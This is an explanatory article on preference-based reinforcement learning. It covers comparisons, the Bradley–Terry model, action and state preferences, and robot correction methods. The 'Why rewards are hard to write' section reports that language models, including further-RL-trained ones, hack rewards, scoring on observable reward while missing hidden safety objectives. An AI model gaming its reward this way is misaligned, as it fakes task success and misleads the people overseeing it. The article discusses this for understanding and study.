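# Feedback types and learning methods in preference-based reinforcement learning

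## Learning from comparisons instead of rewards

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from judgements of the form "this is better than that". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a reward, a number it receives after each step according to a rule that a designer wrote. Here, judgements replace that rule, and they come from an evaluator, usually a person but sometimes another AI model. In experiments, researchers often simulate the evaluator with a program that makes the judgements using a reward function hidden from the agent. The approach began around 2011 with small robots and simulated control tasks, and methods derived from it now help train large language models.

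### Reinforcement learning in brief

A reinforcement learning agent moves through a series of states. In each state it takes an action, and the environment responds with a new state. The transition model, or dynamics, gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. Nothing that happened earlier affects those probabilities, and a problem with this property is a Markov decision process. The agent's own behaviour follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards:

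R(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Because both the policy and the environment can involve chance, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

A very small environment makes these terms concrete. The agent begins in a state called Start and can move to Left or to Right. From Left it can only go on to End. From Right it can go on to Goal or to Dead end. Arriving in Left earns a reward of 2, arriving in Goal earns 5, and every other arrival earns 0. Without discounting, the three possible trajectories have these returns:

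| Trajectory | Rewards on arrival | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Start, Left, End | 2, then 0 | 2 |
| Start, Right, Goal | 0, then 5 | 5 |
| Start, Right, Dead end | 0, then 0 | 0 |

An ordinary agent would receive these rewards as it moved, but a preference-based agent never sees them and has to use an evaluator's answers to work out where to go.

### Why rewards are hard to write

Five numbers are enough to define the rewards in a world with six states, but in most applications somebody has to turn a loosely understood goal into a formula, and small changes to the formula can produce very different behaviour. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) attributes most of the difficulty of designing rewards to four problems: reward hacking, reward shaping, infinite rewards and trade-offs between objectives.

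Reward hacking means collecting the reward without doing the intended task. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded when its camera shows no dirt can earn the reward by covering the dirt up. Capable models also hack rewards. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares the language model DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a sibling that had gone through further reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives their exploit rates as 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. This suggests that further reinforcement learning can increase reward hacking, though the evidence comes from a single model family. Models can also hack rewards without being trained on the task at hand. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), frontier models with no such training scored well on the reward they could observe but poorly on hidden safety objectives.

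Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way, because an agent rewarded only at the goal may wander for a long time before it learns anything. These additions can change which policy is best. An agent learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal, for instance, may collect more reward by riding in loops and getting the same bonus on every lap. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* which additions leave the best policy unchanged. The designer assigns each state a number, called its potential, and gives the agent the potential of the state it enters minus that of the state it leaves. Without discounting, these differences cancel around a closed loop, so circling adds no reward. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other change except rescaling the whole reward can make a worse policy score highest. The designer still has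 to find a potential that guides the agent well.

If an outcome that should never happen has a reward of minus infinity, every policy with any risk of that outcome has an expected return of minus infinity, and the algorithm cannot distinguish a small risk from a large one. Designers therefore use a finite number. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues) discusses an earlier simulation of cancer treatment whose designers set the reward for a patient's death at −60. The full reward function needed four thresholds and eight scores, and the designers noted that these choices strongly influenced the results.

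The cancer simulation also involves a trade-off. A higher dose of chemotherapy shrinks the tumour but increases toxicity, and a single reward has to set how heavily each counts. Often nobody knows the right weighting in advance, so designers try several and look at what the agent does under each, which is already a slow and indirect way of comparing behaviours.

Demonstrations can also replace a reward function, but they require somebody who can perform the task, whereas comparisons only require an evaluator who can recognise better behaviour. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, had swarm robotics in mind, where an expert can hardly show each of many small robots what to do but can still rank the results. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, make a similar point about robots with many joints and non-human bodies.

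Learning from comparisons does not eliminate reward hacking. An agent that maximises a score fitted to human judgements can exploit errors in the fit, and it may also learn to exploit errors in the judgements themselves, a concern that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports from the debate over these methods. Christiano and colleagues found that continuing to collect comparisons during training helps, because the evaluator then sees the exploit and can rate it as worse.

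### Preferences in place of rewards

Wirth and colleagues define a Markov decision process with preferences by its states S, actions A, distribution μ of starting states, transition model δ, discount factor γ, and a function ρ that replaces the reward. For two trajectories τ₁ and τ₂, ρ(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) is the probability that the evaluator judges τ₁ to be better than τ₂. It is a probability because evaluators make mistakes and contradict themselves. The agent has no access to ρ and receives only a finite set of judgements drawn from it. These can concern whole trajectories, single actions, single states, or segments, which are short pieces of a trajectory.

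An evaluator who looks at two trajectories may also decline to pick a winner, and there are two quite different reasons for doing so. Fürnkranz and colleagues separate them by starting from the weaker relation "at least as good as":

- Strict preference: τ₁ is at least as good as τ₂, and τ₂ is not at least as good as τ₁.
- Indifference: each is at least as good as the other.
- Incomparability: neither is at least as good as the other.

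Their version of the cancer problem has all of these. A treatment under which the patient survives is preferred to one under which the patient dies. If the patient dies under both, the treatments are incomparable. If the patient survives under both, one treatment is at least as good as the other when its peak toxicity is no higher and the final tumour is no larger. The two are therefore incomparable if one leaves a smaller tumour but has a higher peak toxicity. Slightly lowering the toxicity of either treatment would leave them incomparable, whereas the same change would break a tie between two equally good treatments.

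Two numeric returns are always either equal or ranked, so a reward function puts all trajectories in a single order and cannot represent incomparable pairs. Wirth and colleagues point out that an algorithm can represent the evaluator by one score per trajectory only if there are no such pairs. Many methods assume this. Christiano and colleagues let their evaluators answer that two clips were equally good or that they could not compare them, then kept the ties as data and discarded the incomparable pairs.

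It remains to say what a good policy is when there is no return to maximise. A policy π produces a given trajectory with probability

Pr(τ) = μ(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × δ(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × δ(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

For a single judgement τ₁ ≻ τ₂, Wirth and colleagues define the best policy as the one that maximises Pr(τ₁) − Pr(τ₂). The best policy usually differs between judgements, so the algorithm assigns a loss to each judgement and minimises a weighted sum of the losses. A designer worried about accidents might want to give more weight to judgements about dangerous trajectories, but the methods in the 2017 survey all weighted every judgement equally and focused their queries on the better trajectories.

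### The Bradley–Terry model

Learning from noisy answers takes some assumption about how an evaluator's underlying scores turn into choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Let R(σ₁) and R(σ₂) be the total scores of two segments. The model sets the probability of preferring σ₁ to

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = exp R(σ₁) / (exp R(σ₁) + exp R(σ₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(σ₂) − R(σ₁)))

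The second form is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

To fit the scores, the algorithm compares these probabilities with the recorded answers and minimises the cross-entropy loss, summed over all comparisons:

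loss = − Σ ( y log P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) + (1 − y) log P(σ₂ ≻ σ₁) )

Here y is 1 if the evaluator chose σ₁, 0 if the evaluator chose σ₂, and ½ for a tie. Suppose the current scores give σ₁ an 88% chance of being chosen. The comparison adds about 0.13 to the loss if the evaluator chooses σ₁ and about 2.1 if the evaluator chooses σ₂. In the second case, fitting moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order. A tie pulls the prediction towards 50%.

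The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every segment's score changes no prediction, and no amount of data can determine that constant. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescale the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation before passing them to the reinforcement learning algorithm. Multiplying every score by a positive constant does change the predictions, because it makes the predicted evaluator more or less consistent. The gap between two fitted scores therefore reflects both the noise in the answers and how much better one option is.

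The model simplifies how people choose. It implies that evaluators almost never make mistakes when the gap between two options' scores is large, but real people click the wrong button at a fairly steady rate. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability of either answer at 5% or more. The model also cannot represent circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because the option with the higher score is always the more probable winner.

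### The learning cycle

Training usually runs in a loop. The agent follows its current policy and records what happens. The algorithm picks two pieces of that behaviour and asks the evaluator which is better. It fits a model to all the answers so far and uses the model to improve the policy. The improved policy then generates new behaviour to ask about. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) describes a loop of this kind. A robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, the algorithm estimates from the rankings how good a policy is, and the robot uses the estimate to choose what to demonstrate next.

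The loop can also stop after a single pass, when an algorithm has a fixed stock of trajectories and judgements and no way to get more. Repeating the loop allows the questions to match the agent's current behaviour. Judgements about a robot that keeps falling over may be little help in deciding which of two ways of walking is better. In the system that Christiano and colleagues built, the stages run at the same time, so the agent goes on practising while people answer. However, the scores the agent learns from change as new answers arrive, and an algorithm that works well with a fixed reward may work badly with a changing one.

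Algorithms differ in what they fit to the answers. Wirth and colleagues distinguish three possibilities:

- A policy. The algorithm adjusts the policy itself until the behaviour it produces agrees with the judgements as far as possible.
- A model of preferences. The algorithm learns to predict which of two options the evaluator would prefer, for example which of two actions in a given state. The agent can then take the action that wins the most predicted comparisons.
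- A utility function. The algorithm learns a numeric score for behaviour, which goes by the name of a learned reward function when it scores single steps. An ordinary reinforcement learning method can then maximise it.

A utility function can score new behaviour without further questions to the evaluator, which saves a lot of human time, but its errors carry over into the policy. Fürnkranz and colleagues argue for predicting a ranking of the actions instead. An agent can choose well without exact scores, but a policy that names only the best action doesn't show which alternatives are worth exploring. A ranking provides that information without requiring exact scores.

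### Origins and relation to human feedback

Researchers had already trained agents on people's reactions, mostly by treating approval as a number. The modern field began at the 2011 European Conference on Machine Learning, where two groups independently introduced preference-based methods. Akrour and colleagues wanted to train swarm robots without a simulator, because simulating a swarm takes a lot of computation and small robots differ from one another even when new. Their expert ranked whole policies, and they aimed to need only a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011) drew on preference learning, the branch of machine learning that predicts rankings, and taught an agent to rank the actions available in each state.

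Both lines of work continued in 2012. The definitions of preference and incomparability above come from the framework by Fürnkranz and colleagues. Akrour and colleagues added a way of choosing which behaviour to show the expert. With this addition, about two dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on the cancer simulation and on mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill.

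The earlier work dealt with small problems and used hand-made descriptions of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues used the same basic approach with neural networks and applied it to Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. People compared clips of one to two seconds instead of whole trajectories, so collecting about a hundred times as many comparisons as the 2012 work took less than ten times as much human time.

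They wrote about preferences, but people now often cite their paper as the start of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). That name came into use a few years later, at first for the same idea. Kaufmann and colleagues treat RLHF as the broader category because it includes numeric ratings, corrections, advice and comments in ordinary language, as well as the comparisons and rankings used in preference-based learning. Usage is not settled, and some researchers reserve "preference-based" for methods that learn a policy directly, but Wirth and colleagues and Christiano and colleagues also include methods that learn a reward function first.

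## Comparing two actions in the same state

An action preference is a judgement that one action is better than another in the same state. The notation a ≻ₛ b means that the evaluator prefers action a to action b in state s. Chess commentators make such judgements when they mark a move as a mistake and print a better one beside it. An action preference only ranks actions against each other, so an algorithm cannot infer from it whether s is a good state. As Fürnkranz and colleagues point out, an excellent move may only prevent an immediate loss, while a bad move can miss a checkmate and still leave the player in a good position.

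### What "better" can mean

The answer depends on what the evaluator assumes will happen after the action. An evaluator may consider only the immediate effect, may assume that the agent acts optimally from then on, or may assume that the agent follows a particular policy, usually its current one. In the small environment from the previous section, these assumptions lead to different judgements about the first move from Start:

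| What follows the first move | Left is worth | Right is worth | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that counts | 2 | 0 | Left |
| Optimal behaviour | 2 | 5 | Right |
| A policy that goes from Right to Dead end | 2 | 0 | Left |
| A policy that goes from Right to Goal | 2 | 5 | Right |

If the policy goes from Right to Goal with probability p, Right is worth 5p, and the preferred action changes at p = 0.4. Two careful evaluators can therefore disagree about the same pair of actions without either making a mistake. An algorithm that pools their answers would treat the disagreement as noise.

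In standard reinforcement learning notation, Qπ(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following policy π, and Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking a in s and then acting optimally. Some researchers use advantages instead. *RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) applies the Bradley–Terry model to each action's optimal advantage, which is Q*(s, a) minus the optimal value of the state. Both actions are taken in the same state, so the state's value cancels and only the difference in Q* remains.

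Judgements of immediate effects are hard to turn into a policy. Suppose an algorithm is given the judgements that Left is better than Right in the short term, and that Goal is better than Dead end once the agent has reached Right. It can't determine whether reaching Goal is worth giving up Left, because neither judgement includes how much better the preferred option is. Wirth and colleagues describe this as a failure to trade off preferences from different states, and cite two earlier studies of human advice that found feedback about long-term results easier to use.

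If the evaluator assumes optimal behaviour after each action, the algorithm only has to choose the most preferred action in every state. The evaluator has to know what optimal behaviour would achieve, though, and this may be unknown. Judging actions relative to a given policy is easier, because the evaluator can watch what that policy does next. But these judgements go out of date as the policy changes. Once the agent has learned to go from Right to Goal, for example, the old preference for Left is wrong.

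Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what this difference means for an algorithm that fits a policy directly to action preferences. Their algorithm minimises

loss = − Σ log σ( α ( log π(a⁺ | s) − log π(a⁻ | s) ) )

where a⁺ is the preferred action, a⁻ is the rejected one, σ is the logistic function and α is a positive constant. Suppose the evaluator's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with scores βQ(s, a), where a larger β means a more consistent evaluator. The loss is then lowest when π(a | s) is proportional to exp((β/α) Q(s, a)). If evaluators judge by optimal values, a single fit gives the best policy for an objective that rewards both high returns and varied choices of action. If they judge by the values of the current policy, the fit gives one step of improvement, and the algorithm needs new judgements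 for the next step.

With β/α = 1 and the values in the table, and ignoring the small bonus for variety, the fitted policy would choose Right about 95% of the time if the evaluator assumed optimal behaviour. It would choose Left about 88% of the time if the evaluator assumed the policy that goes to Dead end. The proof assumes that the policy has a separate probability for every action in every state and that all pairs of actions come up equally often.

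### Preference-based approximate policy iteration

Fürnkranz and colleagues developed preference-based approximate policy iteration, an algorithm that uses judgements relative to the current policy and collects new ones in every round. It extends approximate policy iteration, which Lagoudakis and Parr introduced in 2003. Lagoudakis and Parr's version trains a classifier to pick the best action in each state from a fixed set. The preference-based version instead trains a label ranker, which ranks all the actions in each state.

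The algorithm starts with a random policy and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a sample of states.
2. In each sampled state, try every action several times in a simulator. Each roll-out takes the action once and then follows the current policy, up to a maximum length.
3. For each pair of actions, run a significance test on the roll-outs. If they have numeric returns, a t-test compares the averages. If an evaluator can only say which of two roll-outs is better, a sign test counts the wins on each side.
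4. Store every significant difference as a training example of the form a ≻ₛ b, and ignore the other pairs.
5. Train one classifier for each pair of actions to predict, from the state, which of the two is better.
6. Let the classifiers vote. The new policy takes the action with the most votes in each state.

The small environment shows why repetition helps. Suppose the initial policy goes from Right to Dead end, and the algorithm samples the states Start and Right. In the first round, Left beats Right at Start by 2 to 0, and Goal beats Dead end at Right by 5 to 0. The new policy therefore chooses Left at Start and would choose Goal at Right. In the second round, a roll-out that begins with Right continues to Goal, so Right wins at Start by 5 to 2. This reverses the first-round result at Start without any evaluator having to think about optimal behaviour. The reversal depends on the sample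 including the state Right. Otherwise the algorithm would have had no evidence for changing the policy there, and Left could have kept winning at Start.

In the voting step, the classifier for actions a and b produces a number f(a, b) between 0 and 1, and f(b, a) is 1 − f(a, b). The total for each action is

F(a) = Σ f(a, b), summed over all other actions b

Suppose an agent can push a cart left, push it right or do nothing. In some state, the classifiers give left 0.9 against doing nothing, doing nothing 0.6 against right, and right 0.6 against left. These predictions form a cycle, so the actions would tie if each classifier cast one whole vote. Splitting each vote according to these values gives totals of 1.3 for left, 1.0 for right and 0.7 for doing nothing, so the agent pushes left. Separate classifiers can represent this cycle, but a Bradley–Terry model with one score per action cannot.

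The method needs k(k − 1)/2 classifiers for k actions, so 3 actions require 3 classifiers and 17 require 136. Training time depends mainly on the number of observed preferences, so storing all the classifiers is the larger problem. Fürnkranz and colleagues advise against this kind of ranker when there are very many actions. The method also needs a simulator that can start from any sampled state, a requirement that later methods removed.

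### Results on the pendulum and mountain car

Fürnkranz and colleagues ran their first test on two standard control tasks. In the pendulum task, the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright, and a policy succeeded if the pole stayed up for more than 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds. In mountain car, a policy succeeded if the car got out of the valley in fewer than 75 steps. Both tasks normally have three actions. They also divided the same range of forces into 5, 9 and 17 actions, and added random noise to each action.

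In these experiments, a program, not a person, derived the preferences from numeric returns so that the original classifier method could use the same roll-outs. That method learns from a state only if one action is significantly better than all the others. If two actions tie for best, it discards the state, even if both are far better than the rest. The preference method can learn from any pair with a significant difference, including a pair of bad actions. A third method used the label ranker but trained it only on comparisons between a clearly best action and the other actions.

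The experiments tested 75 parameter settings ten times each, combining five numbers of sampled states, five numbers of roll-outs and three significance levels. As the number of actions grew, the highest success rate fell for the classifier method and for the ranker trained only on clear winners, but stayed about the same for the preference method. The preference method also usually needed fewer simulated steps to reach a given success rate. Since the ranker trained only on clear winners did not perform as well, the improvement must have come mostly from the extra comparisons.

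The next table gives the average fraction of sampled states that produced any training data, and the average fraction of all possible pairs in a state that produced a preference:

| Task | Actions | Usable states, classifier | Usable states, preferences | Usable pairs, classifier | Usable pairs, preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 0.589 | 0.736 | 0.393 | 0.631 |
| Pendulum | 5 | 0.400 | 0.759 | 0.160 | 0.581 |
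| Pendulum | 9 | 0.273 | 0.776 | 0.061 | 0.543 |
| Mountain car | 3 | 0.316 | 0.453 | 0.211 | 0.349 |
| Mountain car | 5 | 0.231 | 0.510 | 0.093 | 0.311 |
| Mountain car | 9 | 0.149 | 0.539 | 0.033 | 0.281 |

Nine actions form 36 pairs, which let the preference method get about 20 comparisons from an average state on the pendulum. The classifier method got the equivalent of about two. With nine forces, neighbouring ones have nearly the same effect, so a single winner is rare, but large differences, such as between a hard push left and a hard push right, are still easy to detect. The figures varied a lot between settings, especially for mountain car, but the pattern was the same on both tasks.

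Fürnkranz and colleagues also tried comparing only two randomly chosen actions in each state. This worked about as well as comparing all of them for the same number of preferences, but worse for the same amount of simulation, because roll-outs of all the actions can be reused in many comparisons. With five actions, rolling out every action in two states can give 20 preferences, while the same number of roll-outs spread over pairs in five states gives at most 5. Comparing all the actions therefore makes sense when simulation is the main constraint. If a person has to make each judgement, there is less reason to collect them all in the same few states.

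### Partial orders and cancer treatment

The t-test needs a numeric return for each roll-out. When some trajectories are incomparable, there may be no such number and no expected return for ranking policies. Fürnkranz and colleagues compare the policies' probabilities of reaching good outcomes instead. They illustrate the idea with four outcomes, A to D. D is the best and A the worst, while B and C lie between them and are incomparable. Two policies produce these outcomes with the following probabilities:

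| | A | B | C | D | At least as good as B | At least as good as C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Policy 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Only B and D are at least as good as B, because C is incomparable with B. Policy 1 is more likely than Policy 2 to reach B or better, to reach C or better, and to reach D. Both policies are certain to reach A or better. Policy 1 therefore dominates Policy 2, even without numerical values for the outcomes. Other pairs of policies may be incomparable, so several policies can be optimal, meaning that no other policy dominates them.

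This also gives a ranking of actions. An action is optimal in a state if at least one undominated policy takes it. Removing the undominated policies and repeating the procedure with the rest gives the second-best actions, and so on, with ties allowed. This calculation would require comparing all policies, so the algorithm uses roll-outs and a sign test instead. Fürnkranz and colleagues left open when such local preferences are enough to recover a policy that is optimal overall.

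They tested the approach on the cancer simulation from the previous section, replacing the numeric reward, which assigned −60 to a patient's death, with the partial order described there. For surviving patients, this order uses a Pareto comparison, which judges toxicity and tumour size separately and so doesn't require weighting one against the other.

A simulated treatment lasts six months, with a monthly dose D of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0. While a tumour is present, the monthly changes are

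change in tumour size = 0.15 × toxicity − 1.2 × (D − 0.5)

change in toxicity = 0.1 × tumour size + 1.2 × (D − 0.5)

On the right-hand side, each quantity is the larger of its current and initial values. For a patient whose tumour size and toxicity both start at 1, the highest dose shrinks the tumour by 0.45 in the first month and raises toxicity by 0.70. The lowest dose lets the tumour grow by 0.63 and lowers toxicity by 0.38.

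The risk of death depends on the sum of tumour size and toxicity, and the dose terms cancel in that sum. Unless the tumour disappears, the dose therefore does not affect the risk of death in the following month and matters only for its later effects. An evaluator who judged doses by the immediate risk of death would usually find them all equal.

For each pair of doses in a state, the algorithm compared ten pairs of roll-outs and stored a preference if one dose won significantly more often. It trained on 1,000 simulated patients. Fürnkranz and colleagues then tested the learned policy on 200 new patients, against four policies that always gave the same dose and one that chose doses at random. The learned policy had the lowest death rate, and the differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. Unlike the random policy, it also achieved a combination of toxicity and tumour size that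 no random mixture of the fixed doses could match. However, beating a fixed dose is a modest achievement for a policy that can respond to the patient's condition, and the comparison did not include a policy trained with the −60 reward. The study therefore shows that the method can work without a numeric reward, but not that it produces better treatments than training with one.

### Judgements from people

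Of the kinds of preference that Wirth and colleagues survey, action preferences are the hardest for the evaluator to give and the easiest for the algorithm to learn from. The evaluator has to foresee the consequences of each action, but the algorithm doesn't need to find out which step of a trajectory mattered. Vatsa and colleagues considered labels for each action too laborious for people, so in practice they asked for comparisons of whole trajectories. Their algorithm then assumes that each step of the better trajectory is likely to be better than the corresponding step of the other one.

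Khorasani and colleagues suggest the opposite, that comparisons in a single state can be easy to collect because an evaluator can look at one frame of a video game instead of a whole video. Both claims may be right, since a frame takes little time to look at but can be difficult to judge. Khorasani and colleagues' experiments don't settle the question because all their evaluators were simulated.

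In several recent robotics projects, a person watches the robot and takes over when something is going wrong, instead of answering questions. The algorithm treats the person's action as better than the one the robot was about to take. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) helps the person anticipate problems by displaying where the agent's proposed action would lead over the next ten steps, about one second of simulated driving. When the person takes over, the algorithm stores the preference for the current state and for the first few predicted states. The labels for the predicted states are guesses, because the person never considered those states separately. Including more predicted states covers more of the dangerous states the agent might reach, but makes the labels less reliable. Four predicted states worked best in the driving task.

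With a human expert, the driving agent reached a success rate of 76% after 10,000 steps, 2,900 of them under human control. The best competing method reached 46%, with 4,900 steps under human control. In a further experiment with a simulated expert, preferences were useful only as an addition to imitating the expert. Imitation alone gave a success rate of 42%, preferences alone gave 4%, and the combination gave 81%.

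Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to real robots in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*. An operator wears a headset that overlays the robot's next 30 planned actions, or 1.5 seconds of movement, on the room. After the operator takes over, the robot's policy keeps making plans, but the robot doesn't carry them out. The algorithm pairs each rejected plan with the 30 actions the robot actually performed from the same state. They compared this method with HG-DAgger, which imitates human corrections, on four tasks, including folding a towel and a toy cooking task with a pot, carrot and lid.

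With five correction episodes per condition, the average success rate rose from 44.0% to 70.3% for a policy that generates movements by gradually removing noise, and from 57.8% to 76.9% for a pretrained model that acts on camera images and written instructions. These gains reflect both earlier takeovers and the use of preferences, so they don't measure the effect of the preferences alone.

*PreferenceFlow* (2026), a robotics method, compares sequences of actions rather than single actions. It pairs human and robot sequences that start in the same state, but notes that later states may differ because the person reacts to what happens along the way. The label therefore means that the human sequence is preferred as a whole, and some of its individual actions may be no better than the robot's.

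There is also evidence that a takeover often reflects the robot's recent lack of progress rather than a judgement about its current action. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks, for a total of about 200,000 steps. The quality of the robot's current action was almost the same whether or not people took over, but before takeovers the robot had stopped making progress over the preceding steps. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) allows for the delay before people take over by marking several actions before each takeover as undesirable.

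The corrections were also often poor. They were further from optimal than people's ordinary demonstrations, and in the same states the robot's final policy chose actions at least as valuable as the human ones. Teegavarapu and colleagues think that people and robots had often settled on different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. A correction may then be the better action if the person stays in control, but the worse one if the robot takes over again, because the person has judged the action relative to a policy that the robot doesn't follow. A preview of the robot's plan might reduce this problem by showing the person what the robot would do next.

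Roll-outs can still supply action preferences without human judgement. *JevVLA* (2026) describes a robot policy that learns from several candidate actions tried from the same observation. The preferred actions are those that led to success. If all the candidates lead to the same final outcome, the algorithm gets no comparison from that observation. The method is close to the 2012 procedure and has the same weakness in states where every available action eventually fails.

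Immediate judgements are more natural in recommendation systems, where a user sees two items and clicks on one. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2026), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, study a learner that chooses a pair of options in every state it visits, observes which one wins, and moves to a state that may depend on the pair. They score each option by its probability of beating a randomly chosen opponent, known as its Borda score, because the preferences may be circular. If an option has an even chance against itself, the Borda scores in the cart example are 0.6 for left, 0.5 for right and 0.4 for doing nothing, the same order as the weighted vote.

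The learner tries to minimise the sum of losses based on these scores over an episode, and Tsuchiya and colleagues prove bounds on its cumulative regret. Immediate preferences don't show how to trade off one state against another. Adding the losses provides that trade-off, but only by assuming that a difference of 0.1 in Borda score counts equally in every state, even if the choice is trivial in one state and important in another.

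## Comparing two states

A state preference, written s₁ ≻ s₂, is a judgement that state s₁ is better than state s₂. It can compare any two states, whereas an action preference compares only actions in the same state. For example, a chess player may prefer one endgame position to another even if the two could never arise in the same game.

Wirth and colleagues (2017) take s₁ ≻ s₂ to mean that some action available in s₁ is better than every action available in s₂. A preliminary survey by Wirth and Fürnkranz (2013) used a stricter definition, in which the preference had to hold whichever action the agent took in either state. The small environment from the first section shows the difference. If we include the reward for arriving in each state, Left leads to a total of 2, and Right leads to 5 or 0, depending on the next move. Right is better by the 2017 definition because the agent can go on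 to Goal. Neither state is better by the 2013 definition, because going from Right to Dead end is worse than any outcome from Left.

### Immediate and long-term judgements

As with actions, an evaluator can judge a state by what it brings at once or by what it makes possible later:

| State | Reward on arrival | Reward on arrival plus the best possible future |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 2 |
| Right | 0 | 5 |
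| Goal | 5 | 5 |
| Dead end | 0 | 0 |
| End | 0 | 0 |

The immediate judgement again favours Left, and the long-term judgement favours Right. An agent at Start that moves to the preferred of the two neighbouring states will choose correctly only with the long-term judgement.

An agent that plans several steps ahead must still trade off immediate judgements from different states. Suppose it can visit either Goal once or Left three times. If Goal is worth 5 and Left is worth 2, the three visits to Left are better, with a total of 6. If Left is worth only 1, they total 3 and Goal is better. The evaluator ranks Goal above Left in both cases, so the agent cannot make the choice from the ranking alone. Wirth and colleagues make the same objection to immediate state preferences in general.

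Long-term judgements avoid this problem by giving the evaluator the difficult task of estimating how things will turn out from each state. Wirth and colleagues consider this slightly less demanding than comparing actions, because the evaluator doesn't have to work out what each action would lead to. It still takes expertise, which may be why the largest studies used board games, where experts had already recorded their opinions.

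### Fitting a score to the judgements

An evaluator can't compare every pair of states, so the algorithm has to generalise. The usual approach describes each state by a list of numerical features φ(s) and gives it the score

U(s) = θ · φ(s)

which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The algorithm looks for weights θ that give the preferred state the higher score in each pair, which means that

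θ · (φ(s₁) − φ(s₂)) > 0

Halving all the weights would not change the order of any two states, so this condition leaves the scale of the scores open. A ranking support vector machine fixes the scale by asking for a lead of at least 1. It minimises

½‖θ‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − θ · (φ(s₁) − φ(s₂)))

where the sum runs over all the judgements. The second term, known as the hinge loss, is zero for a pair with a lead of 1 or more and grows steadily as the lead shrinks or turns negative. The first term keeps the weights small, and the constant C determines how closely the scores follow the data. An ordinary support vector machine separates two classes of points with the widest possible gap. The ranking version does the same with the differences between states.

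For example, suppose the features of a chess position are the material advantage, measured in pawns, and the number of enemy pieces under attack, with weights of 0.5 and 0.2. If the preferred position has a material advantage three pawns larger but one fewer enemy piece under attack, its score is higher by 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, and the loss is zero. If both positions have the same material advantage and the preferred one has two more enemy pieces under attack, its score is higher by only 0.4. The scores rank the positions correctly, but the pair still adds 0.6 to the loss. If the evaluator had preferred the other position, the loss would be 1.4.

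The idea is older than the field of preference learning. In 1988, Gerald Tesauro, who wrote the backgammon program TD-Gammon, proposed training a neural network on pairs of positions. The network had two identical halves, and after training either half could score a position by itself. Variants of this method later helped tune the chess computer Deep Blue.

### Choosing an action by looking one step ahead

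If U(s) reflects long-term prospects, it already accounts for everything that happens after the agent reaches s. The agent therefore only has to consider where each action is likely to take it next:

π(s) = the action a with the highest value of Σ δ(s′ | s, a) U(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and δ is the transition model. This policy is called a one-step lookahead.

The agent cannot compute the sum from the scores alone. Suppose that Left scores 2 and Right scores 5, but moving right from Start succeeds only with probability q and otherwise takes the agent to End, which scores 0. Moving right is then worth 5q, which is more than 2 only if q is above 0.4. Comparisons of states give no information about q. Wirth and colleagues note that an exact calculation requires a known transition model and a discrete state space, and later methods had to learn a model or work without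 one. An agent that has learned to rank the actions in each state does not need to compute the sum, since it takes the top-ranked action.

When outcomes depend on chance, the agent also needs to know how much better one state is than the other, but the evaluator gave only their order. Scores of 5 for Right and 2 for Left fit the judgement that Right is better, but so do scores of 3 and 2. With q = 0.6, moving right is worth 3 under the first pair, so the agent goes right. Under the second pair, it is worth 1.8, so the agent goes left.

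Neither problem arises in chess or Othello. The rules are a complete transition model, and every move leads to exactly one position, so the order of the positions is enough to choose a move. The program doesn't know how the opponent will reply, but it can assume the reply will be the worst one for the program. It can then search several moves ahead, still using only the order of the scores.

### Chess annotations

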